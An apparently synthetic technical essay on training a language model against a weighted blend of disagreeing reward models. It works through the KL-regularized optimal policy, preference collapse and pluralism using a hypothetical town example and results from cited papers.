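# Optimizing a policy against a weighted blend of disagreeing reward models

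## Training one language model against several reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to give answers numerical scores, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RLHF as the standard recipe for training a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text, except in fields where a program can check whether an answer is right.

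Developers often have more than one reward model. They may train one for helpfulness and another for safety, one for each group of users, or several copies of the same one to guard against mistakes. These reward models disagree, and developers usually merge their scores into a single number before the language model learns from them. How much of the disagreement users could still find in the finished model depends on why the reward models disagreed and how the developer merged their scores.

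### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and replies by sampling from that distribution. Researchers call the distribution the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gave the pipeline its familiar form. The second paper describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave a batch of pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one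 number. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r(x, y), and that a person asked to choose between y₁ and y₂ picks y₁ with probability

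P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. Reward training fits the scores to the verdicts by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. The loss is small when the winning answer scores much higher and large when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

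The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted verdict. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest or median of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary zero. They fixed the level with a small extra penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

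Unlike an election, a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, from an unlimited set of possible answers. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call this problem generalization and separate it from aggregation, which is deciding what score an answer should get when people disagree about it. Voting theory deals with aggregation over a fixed list of candidates, while research on RLHF has, in their judgment, concentrated almost entirely on generalization.

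### The training objective

Once the reward model exists, training searches for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers. The other term penalizes distance from the reference model π_ref, which is the language model before reward training. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. Suppose the reference model gives each of three answers a probability of one third. The divergence is 0 for a policy that keeps these probabilities, log 1.5 (about 0.41) for one that divides its replies evenly between two of the answers, and log 3 (about 1.10) for one that always gives the same answer. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β means strong optimization. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*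 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/β as the coefficient instead, so a large β there means strong optimization.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on. The paper also tests what happens as the penalty shrinks. Under light optimization, human judges liked the summaries better than before. Under heavier optimization, their approval fell while the predicted reward did not, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. This is called overoptimization, and it is one reason to use more than one reward model.

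### Where several scores become one

Suppose now that there are K reward models, r₁ to r_K. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, write the problem as K separate maximizations over the same policy, which in general have no common solution. The dominant workaround is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y),

and training then proceeds exactly as before, with R in place of r. If the weights sum to one, R is an averaged reward. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, have a general term for any rule that merges several objectives into one scalar, a "commensurating function", and they note that many philosophers deny that values can be traded against each other in this way at all. A pipeline with one scalar reward has taken the opposite side of that argument, whatever its designers think about it.

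The training algorithm samples some answers, scores each one with every reward model, and combines each answer's scores into R. The step that updates the language model receives only R. Liang and colleagues observe that methods that adapt the weights during training still combine the scores into one scalar before each update.

Normalizing the combined reward can lose more information. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails on both rewards and the other passes on one, the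 advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. They are the same if the other answer passes on both. The paper proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) adopts this method for a language model whose reinforcement learning covers instruction following, human preference, tool use and safety.

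Normalizing each reward separately restores resolution when the rewards agree, but it is less clear that it helps when they conflict. Liu and colleagues describe a case with three answers in which one reward gives the first two answers a 1 and the third a 0, while the other reward does the reverse. Every answer then has a total of 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They write that their method would produce a non-zero signal here, but by their own formula, two equally weighted rewards that are exactly opposed still cancel after normalization and leave the policy unchanged.

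### Why reward models disagree

The simplest source of disagreement between reward models is error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks, identical except for the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two copies with different pretraining seeds ranked the same 16 candidate answers, they chose different top answers more than half the time. Training a policy on the rewards moved it toward text on which the copies agreed even less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows the same thing on a very small scale. Ten identically configured reward models, trained on the same data, gave widely different scores to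 one factual answer about who created Superman, a disagreement that doesn't reflect any difference in values.

When reward models disagree because people hold different values, each model can be right about the people it describes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) states the assumption formally: the population contains several types of person, and each type i makes Bradley-Terry choices according to its own reward function r_i. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while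 low-income students lose information about how to pay for college.

The last source of disagreement is criteria, which can conflict even for one person. Most people care about both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a request for something dangerous puts the two in conflict. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A public dataset from Anthropic contains one set of comparisons that raters made for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on both sets together gets no information about which criterion a rater was using.

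Training itself may cause some of the conflict between criteria. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety, helpfulness, or both, in either order, never learned to act safely and helpfully at once, although the training data contained examples of such behavior. A trade-off measured on trained models can therefore be more severe than the task requires.

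The distinction matters because the same formula for R means something different in each of the three cases. If five copies of a reward model differ by chance, their average estimates one underlying quantity, probably better than any single copy does. If two reward models describe two groups of people, their average reflects a decision about how much each group counts, and doesn't estimate what either group believes. If the reward models score different criteria, the weights express how much harm a developer will accept in exchange for more help.

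Disagreement in real preference data comes from both carelessness and conviction. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from each. In the earlier summarization project, researchers who shared a definition of a good summary also agreed only about 73% of the time, so a fair amount of disagreement can arise without any deep difference in values. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, argue instead that disagreements in human feedback are often substantive. Siththaranjan and colleagues group all these cases under "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's income, the criterion in use or a passing lapse of attention.

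### Two divided groups and three answers

A small hypothetical example lets us compare rules for combining rewards. A prompt asks whether a town should close its main street to cars. Answer A argues for closing it, B argues against, and C avoids taking a side. The town has two groups of equal size, each with its own reward model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from group 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
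| Score from group 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability under the reference model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each group's favorite answer is the other group's least favorite, and both groups rate C slightly above their least favorite. Under the reference model, each group's expected reward is 5/3, about 1.67. The table is based on the strong assumption that a 4 from group 1 counts for as much as a 4 from group 2.

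Suppose the company has no record of who belongs to which group and asks residents to compare A with B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of group 1 picks A 98% of the time and a member of group 2 picks A 2% of the time, so the combined vote splits evenly. The vote also splits evenly in a different town where every resident scores A and B the same and answers more or less at random. A language model can give everyone in that second town either answer, but in the first town each answer badly disappoints half the residents.

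A single Bradley-Terry reward cannot represent the difference. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain that such a model has only one way to register a split vote, which is to shrink the gap between the two scores. At 50/50 the gap is zero in both towns. (Many pipelines lose even the split, since they reduce several people's votes on a pair to the majority's verdict before training starts.)

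An obvious repair is to let the reward model output a spread as well as a score. In the usual version each answer has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a person picks y₁ is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot pin these numbers down. Double every r and every s and all the predicted votes stay the same. An exact tie is more stubborn still: with r₁ = r₂ the formula gives one half whatever the spreads are, so the vote between A and B carries no information about how divided the residents are. Their solution is to collect a different kind of data. For some answers they add two coarse labels, which record whether the answer clears a low bar of quality and whether it clears a high one. That gives two equations for the two unknowns, r and s.

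Training a separate reward model for each group prevents the problem if the developer knows which group each person belongs to. The developer can then see that each group's scores for A and B are four points apart, in opposite directions. If the developer doesn't know the groups, a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

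### What it could mean for diversity to survive

People who say that a trained model should preserve diversity can mean several different things, including influence, spread, protection and choice. A policy may satisfy one of these and fail the rest.

A group has influence if some change in its scores, with everyone else's held fixed, would change the policy. This is a weak condition. A group with a weight of 1% in the averaged reward can meet it even if the policy never gives that group's favorite answer. If a group has no influence, the policy would be the same whatever scores the group gave.

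Spread means that answers appear in proportion to their support. For the divided town, the policy would answer A half the time and B half the time. This is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, in which the model is as likely to give a particular answer to a prompt as the population it should represent. They think this is useful for simulating surveys but less useful for applications like customer support. They also warn that somebody has to choose the population, and that the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it.

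They also measured this loss of spread by comparing the answers of pretrained models and their fine-tuned counterparts with those of human respondents on survey questions from several countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions. Against respondents in the United States, the distance rose after fine-tuning from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The fine-tuned models had been through more than reward training, so these figures show a loss of spread but not which step caused it.

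Protection means that no group's expected reward falls below a stated floor. In the example, one natural floor is each group's expected reward before training, 5/3. A policy that always gives A fails this test because it raises group 1 to 4 but drops group 2 to 0. None of the three kinds of pluralistic model that Sorensen and colleagues define guarantees such a floor. The closest thing in their work is a type of benchmark that scores answers by the separate ratings of a "jury" of people. Depending on the level of inequality aversion chosen, the combined score ranges from the plain average to the rating of the worst-off juror.

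Choice means a user can still get the answer their group prefers, by asking for it or changing a setting. This is steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully takes on a perspective that someone specifies, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization to a single user as a case of it. A model can have either choice or spread without the other. If it tosses a coin between A and B, it has perfect spread, but a resident who wants the case against closing the street gets the case for it half the time and has no way to change that. A model that always answers A unless a user requests the other side offers full choice with no spread. Developers will also want to limit steering by ruling out some perspectives, such as hate speech, and where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgment.

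The remaining kind in Sorensen and colleagues' scheme, Overton pluralism, is named after the political term for the range of views that a public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together, for instance in one reply that gives the case for closing the street and the case against. This concerns the content of a single reply, whereas spread concerns how often different replies occur, so Overton pluralism doesn't match any of the four tests. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to write such replies directly. Whether a blend of reward models would favor them depends on how both groups score two-sided replies, and people's preference for confident answers may lower those scores. The example contains no such reply. C mentions neither case, which is perhaps why both groups give it a 1.

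## What an averaged reward keeps and what it discards

If the company gives the town's two groups equal weight, the averaged reward is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the language model learns only from these three numbers. When training includes a KL penalty, a few lines of algebra give the exact policy that maximizes the objective for any reward, so we can work out most of what averaging does in theory before looking at experiments.

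### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y and R is the averaged reward. Since R(y) equals β log e^(R(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ).

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the quantities π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) added up to one. They don't, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

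π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The choice of policy doesn't affect β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. This policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

In the example, the reference model assigns equal probability to all three answers, so the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentiated rewards. With β = 1, these are e², about 7.39, for A and B, and e, about 2.72, for C. The optimal policy answers A 42% of the time, B 42% and C 16%.

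The last form of the objective also shows that improving it always brings the policy closer to π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that anyone who wants varied answers should first check whether π* is varied. The algebra assumes that the network can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum, but in practice both assumptions hold only approximately.

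### Only the mean counts

The optimal policy π* depends on the reward models only through their weighted mean R, so any two sets of reward models with the same R have the same π* at every β.

If everyone in the town where residents score A and B the same gave the three answers scores of 2, 2 and 1, the company would train exactly the same model there as in the divided town, with the same probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%. It would also train that model for a town where one group scores A at 100 and B at −96 and the other group does the reverse, provided both groups score C at 1.

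Even the expected reward is the same in all these towns, about 1.84 for every resident, but the value of individual replies differs. In the agreeable town each reply is worth 2 or 1 to whoever reads it, while in the divided town a resident has a 42% chance of a reply worth 4 and a 42% chance of one worth nothing. Someone who uses the model every day might not mind, since good and bad replies even out, but many people will ask about the main street only once.

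### Geometric and arithmetic means

The same formula gives the policy each group would get if the company trained only on that group's scores. With β = 1, group 1's policy answers A 93.6% of the time, C 4.7% and B 1.7%. Group 2's policy is the same with A and B swapped.

Write π₁ to π_K for these separate optimal policies. Raise each one to the power of its weight and multiply them together. The weights sum to one, so the reference model appears in the product exactly once, and the exponents add up to the averaged reward divided by β. After rescaling,

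π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ · … · π_K(y)^w_K.

The policy trained on the averaged reward is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the groups' own policies, rescaled to sum to one. *PoEM* (2026) calls this a product of experts. The method also handles coefficients that don't sum to one, by combining each policy's log-ratio to the reference model (log π_k − log π_ref) instead of the policy itself. A trained policy may not be exactly optimal for its reward, so the method combines the rewards the policies actually represent, which may differ from the ones their developers specified.

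A policy mixture draws one of the groups' policies at random for each request, so its output distribution is the arithmetic mean of theirs. With equal weights and β = 1, this mean looks similar to their geometric mean, but the two diverge quickly.

| Case | Trained on the averaged reward | Mixture of the groups' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, β = 1 | A 42%, B 42%, C 16% | A 48%, B 48%, C 5% |
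| Weights 0.6 and 0.4, β = 1 | A 59%, B 26%, C 15% | A 57%, B 38%, C 5% |
| Weights 0.6 and 0.4, β = 0.1 | A 99.97%, B 0.03% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Equal weights, β = 0.1, both groups score C at 2.5 | A 0.7%, B 0.7%, C 98.7% | A 50%, B 50% |

A geometric mean is small whenever one of its factors is very small, so an answer becomes unlikely if any group with a substantial weight would almost never give it. With an arithmetic mean, an answer can stay common because just one group would often give it.

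Averaging can find a compromise that either group's own policy would almost never produce. The last row of the table changes the example so that both groups find C fairly good. At β = 0.1, each group's own policy would still give C only about three times in ten million replies, because each group has a favorite that it likes much better. The geometric mean of those two policies gives C almost every time, and each group's expected reward is 2.49, compared with 2.0 under the mixture.

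In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the geometric formula to combine models that were already trained. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), their method, multi-objective decoding, raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product. This requires one trained model per reward, whereas training on the weighted sum requires a new run for every choice of weights. However, all the models have to be in memory at once.

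Shi and colleagues compared this decoding method with retraining and with merging, which averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. On a summarization task with rewards for quality and faithfulness, they tried eleven pairs of weights, and decoding generally gave better combinations of the two rewards than either alternative. On an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, decoding beat merging for every pair of rewards, and by 12.8% overall when all three were weighted equally. Retraining was better than decoding at balancing harmlessness against humor.

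If retraining and decoding both reached π*, they would perform alike, so the gaps in both directions show how far practice is from the formula. Part of the gap comes from decoding, because the product formula holds for whole answers and applying it one token at a time is an approximation. Always taking the top token also removes random variation, so the method always returns the same answer for a given prompt and set of weights. A user can still change the weights for each request, and can even put all the weight on one model.

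### Does averaging erase the disagreement?

Someone who thinks that averaging throws away the diversity captured by the reward models could argue as follows.

1. The separate reward models record a real disagreement between groups.
2. The policy learns only from their weighted mean.
3. Many different patterns of disagreement have the same mean.
4. A policy that maximizes a mean settles on the answer with the highest mean.
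5. So the recorded disagreement doesn't survive in the trained model.

Some of the differences between the reward models are error, so whether they reflect a real disagreement depends on the data. Even if they do, the policy learns only from the mean, and many different disagreements have the same mean. Nobody could tell from the company's trained model whether it came from the divided town or the agreeable one, whatever the value of β.

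Averaging loses information about the disagreement, but each group's scores still matter. Take the weights 0.6 and 0.4 at β = 0.1, where the policy gives B in only 0.03% of replies. If group 2's score for B rose from 4 to 7, B's average would rise from 1.6 to 2.8, past A's 2.4, and the policy would answer B 98% of the time. So group 2 has influence in the sense defined earlier, even while the policy almost never gives the answer it prefers. The policy barely changes until group 2's score for B gets close to 6, then switches almost entirely to B. This influence depends on how strongly a group's scores favor an answer as well as on the group's weight, so the scale of each reward model is important.

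The policy settles on the highest mean only in the limit as β approaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The result is correct, but the guarantee is weak. Under the 0.6 and 0.4 weights at β = 0.1, B appears only about once in 3,000 replies.

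When the policy still varies its replies, the variation has little to do with disagreement. The policy splits its replies between A and B because their average rewards are tied, and it splits them just as evenly in the agreeable town, where nobody disagrees. If A's average rises above B's, the replies vary less, however strongly the minority feels about B. A company therefore can't conclude from varied answers that its model reflects the town's views.

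The loss is clearest in protection. With the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, group 2's expected reward falls below its starting level of 1.67 even under light optimization. It is about 1.2 at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 0.1. Averaging can still preserve choice. A resident who explicitly asks for the case against closing the street has sent a different prompt, and both groups' reward models may well give a high score to a response that makes that case.

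### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, named the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". They start with a single reward model and two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model captures this split by scoring the more popular answer very slightly higher, but a policy that maximizes the reward without any penalty gives that answer every time.

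Xiao and colleagues propose a standard called preference matching, under which an answer's probability is proportional to e^r. The policy then produces any two answers in the same ratio as the Bradley-Terry model splits votes between them. They prove that, to meet this standard, the objective has to be the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are, up to terms that don't affect the result. This is equivalent to the expected reward with an ordinary KL penalty, where β = 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability.

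The worked example meets these conditions at β = 1, so 42%, 42% and 16% is a preference-matching policy for the averaged reward. But it doesn't match the residents' preferences. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 95% of group 1 and 27% of group 2 would choose A over C, or 61% of the town, while the policy gives A in 73% of the replies that are either A or C. The mismatch remains because preference matching reproduces only the preferences implied by the averaged reward, and averaging has already discarded the differences between the two groups.

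Real reference models are far from uniform, and Xiao and colleagues blame this for collapse in ordinary RLHF. At β = 1, the odds between two answers after training are the reference model's odds times the odds implied by the reward. If the reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, and people prefer the second answer 70% to 30%, the trained model still gives the first answer 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's preference within a pair was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's was much more even.

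They suspect that length explains much of this, since each added word lowers a text's probability, and that makes the finding less alarming. There are thousands of ways to word the case against closing a street, and each one is very improbable, so a ratio of 99 to 1 between the probabilities of two texts doesn't imply the same ratio between the opinions they express.

The proposed remedy, preference matching, has had mixed results. Applied directly to OPT-1.3B, it produced text that didn't read as natural language, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. A conditional version, which rewards entropy only for answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, fixed this. At β = 1 it reduced the mismatch between the policy's odds and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on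 OPT-1.3B. But the closer match evidently didn't make answers more varied on Llama-2-7B, where measured entropy was lower than with ordinary RLHF (0.79 against 1.05) and answers were more than twice as long.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) arrives at a similar diagnosis through social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. It proves that when subpopulations disagree, ordinary RLHF amplifies the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. So does direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper traces this to the KL penalty's two jobs, keeping answers varied and keeping them close to the reference model, which share one coefficient. The proposed method gives each job its own. With α as the price of losing entropy and β as the pull toward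 the reference model, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(R(y)/α).

A developer can now raise α to keep more spread without tying the model more tightly to the reference. In the town with weights 0.6 and 0.4, setting α to 1 again gives shares of 59%, 26% and 15%, whatever β is. The majority's lead in the average still determines how unequal the shares are.

### Collapse as the correct solution

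GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, make the most direct case that the objective itself causes the loss of variety. They compare two answers under the optimal policy, which removes Z from the formula:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

When β is small, a slightly higher reward makes an answer far more likely. The paper gives 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A model that then gives only one answer has correctly optimized the objective its developers chose.

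The policy therefore keeps giving both groups' favorite answers only if their averaged rewards are nearly tied, and how nearly depends on β. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, A's averaged reward is 0.08 higher than B's. At β = 0.1 the policy answers A 69% of the time, but at β = 0.01 it answers B only 0.03% of the time again. When optimization is strong (small β), a tiny difference in weights has about the same effect as a large one.

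If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their reference-model ratio at every β. A and B therefore split evenly in the example only because the reference model was neutral between them. If it had made B ten times as likely as A, equal weights would have preserved that ratio, even though the groups are the same size and have equally strong preferences.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which matters more. If the reference model still favors B by ten to one and the weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, A's average reward is 0.8 higher than B's. B remains the more common answer when β is above about 0.35, and A is more common when β is below that.

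GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter model to produce either "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either digit and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one digit, usually "1", which was more likely before training. Under the formula, the two digits should keep their original ratio. A run that lost one digit entirely must have started with a very lopsided ratio or gone past the optimum, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective as cleanly as the algebra does.

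The proposed fix, mode anchored reward augmentation, picks a threshold for a good answer and adjusts the reward of every answer above it so that they all end up equally likely. In a test with a small chat model trained on open-ended requests, the better of its two versions averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. Another diversity measure, based on meaning, was the same as with GRPO and lower than before training.

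Whether the fix would help the divided town depends on the threshold. With the weights 0.6 and 0.4, the averages are 2.4, 1.6 and 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would give A and B equal shares, and a threshold of 2 would leave only A. In both cases the method uses only the averages, so it can't distinguish an answer that everybody finds mediocre from one that a minority loves and everyone else dislikes, and it would often discard both.

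Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. Standard training uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), minimizing it makes a policy pick one peak of the target distribution and ignore the rest. The paper recommends approximating the forward KL instead, which averages over the target's answers and so penalizes a policy for missing any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast applies to models too simple to fit the target. A flexible model trained to the optimum will reproduce the target with either direction, so it will have only one peak if the target does.

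GX-Chen and colleagues find that using a forward KL as the penalty for leaving the reference model changes the target to β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.1, B gets a probability of about 4%, compared with 0.03% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward version gives B about 0.4%. The two penalties aren't directly comparable at equal β, but a minority's answer shrinks in proportion to β under the forward version and exponentially under the usual one. They are right that neither penalty prevents collapse, though the difference in speed could matter quite a lot for a minority.

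### When training goes past the optimum

Even if π* is evenly split, the trained policy may not be. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute this to common answers coming up more often in training and so getting larger updates. In their idealized model, the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate of p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's current average.

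Suppose the company trains without a KL penalty on average rewards of 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and the policy has by chance reached 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. The policy's average reward is then 1.7, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.3. A's update is proportional to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and B's to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A therefore gains on B even though their rewards are identical, and its share of later updates grows with its lead.

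Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when a policy maximizes expected reward, and that a KL penalty only resists it. The penalty is more useful than they suggest, because it gives the objective a single optimum, which is an even split when the averaged reward is tied and the reference model is neutral. Their argument is strongest for training with a very weak penalty or none, which is common when a program checks the answers.

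*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies that case, with β set to zero and rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Any division of the replies among the correct answers then earns the same reward, so the objective neither favors nor opposes variety. In a small simulation starting from equal probabilities, GRPO drifted toward whichever correct answer happened to come up more often in the early samples. Once an answer's probability falls far below one over the number of samples per prompt, it rarely appears again, so it can't recover. At 0.03%, B would turn up in about one in 190 groups of 16 samples.

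If the same thing happened with the tied average in the divided town, the model would end up always arguing for closing the street or always arguing against it, depending on luck. One group would get 4 and the other 0, even though the average treated them equally. This is an extrapolation, because the simulation used pass-or-fail rewards and learned scores are seldom exactly tied.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of already common answers and makes the policy give answers in proportion to their rewards. For the averages 2.4, 1.6 and 1, this would mean 48% A, 32% B and 20% C, a much better result for group 2 than 0.03%. But Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and adding 10 to each would change the policy to about 35%, 33% and 31%. The method therefore suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as a measured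 yield, better than scores learned from comparisons.

### A test on moral dilemmas

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did not find that reward maximization does worst on questions with several defensible answers. The researchers had expected that result, which would follow if maximization drives out variety. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed, human-written scoring rubrics. One part contains everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a particular theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The reward adds up the rubric items that an answer satisfies and subtracts those that mark faults. Scoring with GPT-5 throughout training would have been too expensive, so they trained a small judge model to imitate it. The judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas and 69% on the theory questions.

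The table compares four reward-maximizing algorithms (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) with FlowRL by the average score of a single answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. FlowRL trains the policy to match a distribution in which better answers are more likely but worse ones keep some probability.

| Method | Everyday, Qwen2.5-7B | Everyday, Llama3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
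| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DAPO, a reward maximizer, did best in all four columns. FlowRL came second in three of them and beat PPO and GRPO in all four, so the results depended at least as much on which reward maximizer was used as on whether one was used.

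To find out why variety didn't help, Zhang and colleagues took 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapped them by meaning. In all six cases they present, the answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, one for each way of solving the problem, while the answers to moral dilemmas formed a single cluster. They also compared individual answers to a dilemma in which a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for praising a poor dress. Two answers from each of three methods, including FlowRL, all covered the same pros and cons and gave much the same advice, which was to publish an honest but constructive review and talk to the brand privately.

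This is good evidence that a question can have several defensible answers without its reward having several peaks. The blogger's dilemma looks like the version of the town example in which both groups score C at 2.5. If a compromise suits everyone fairly well, a policy that always gives it loses little except variety in its answers.

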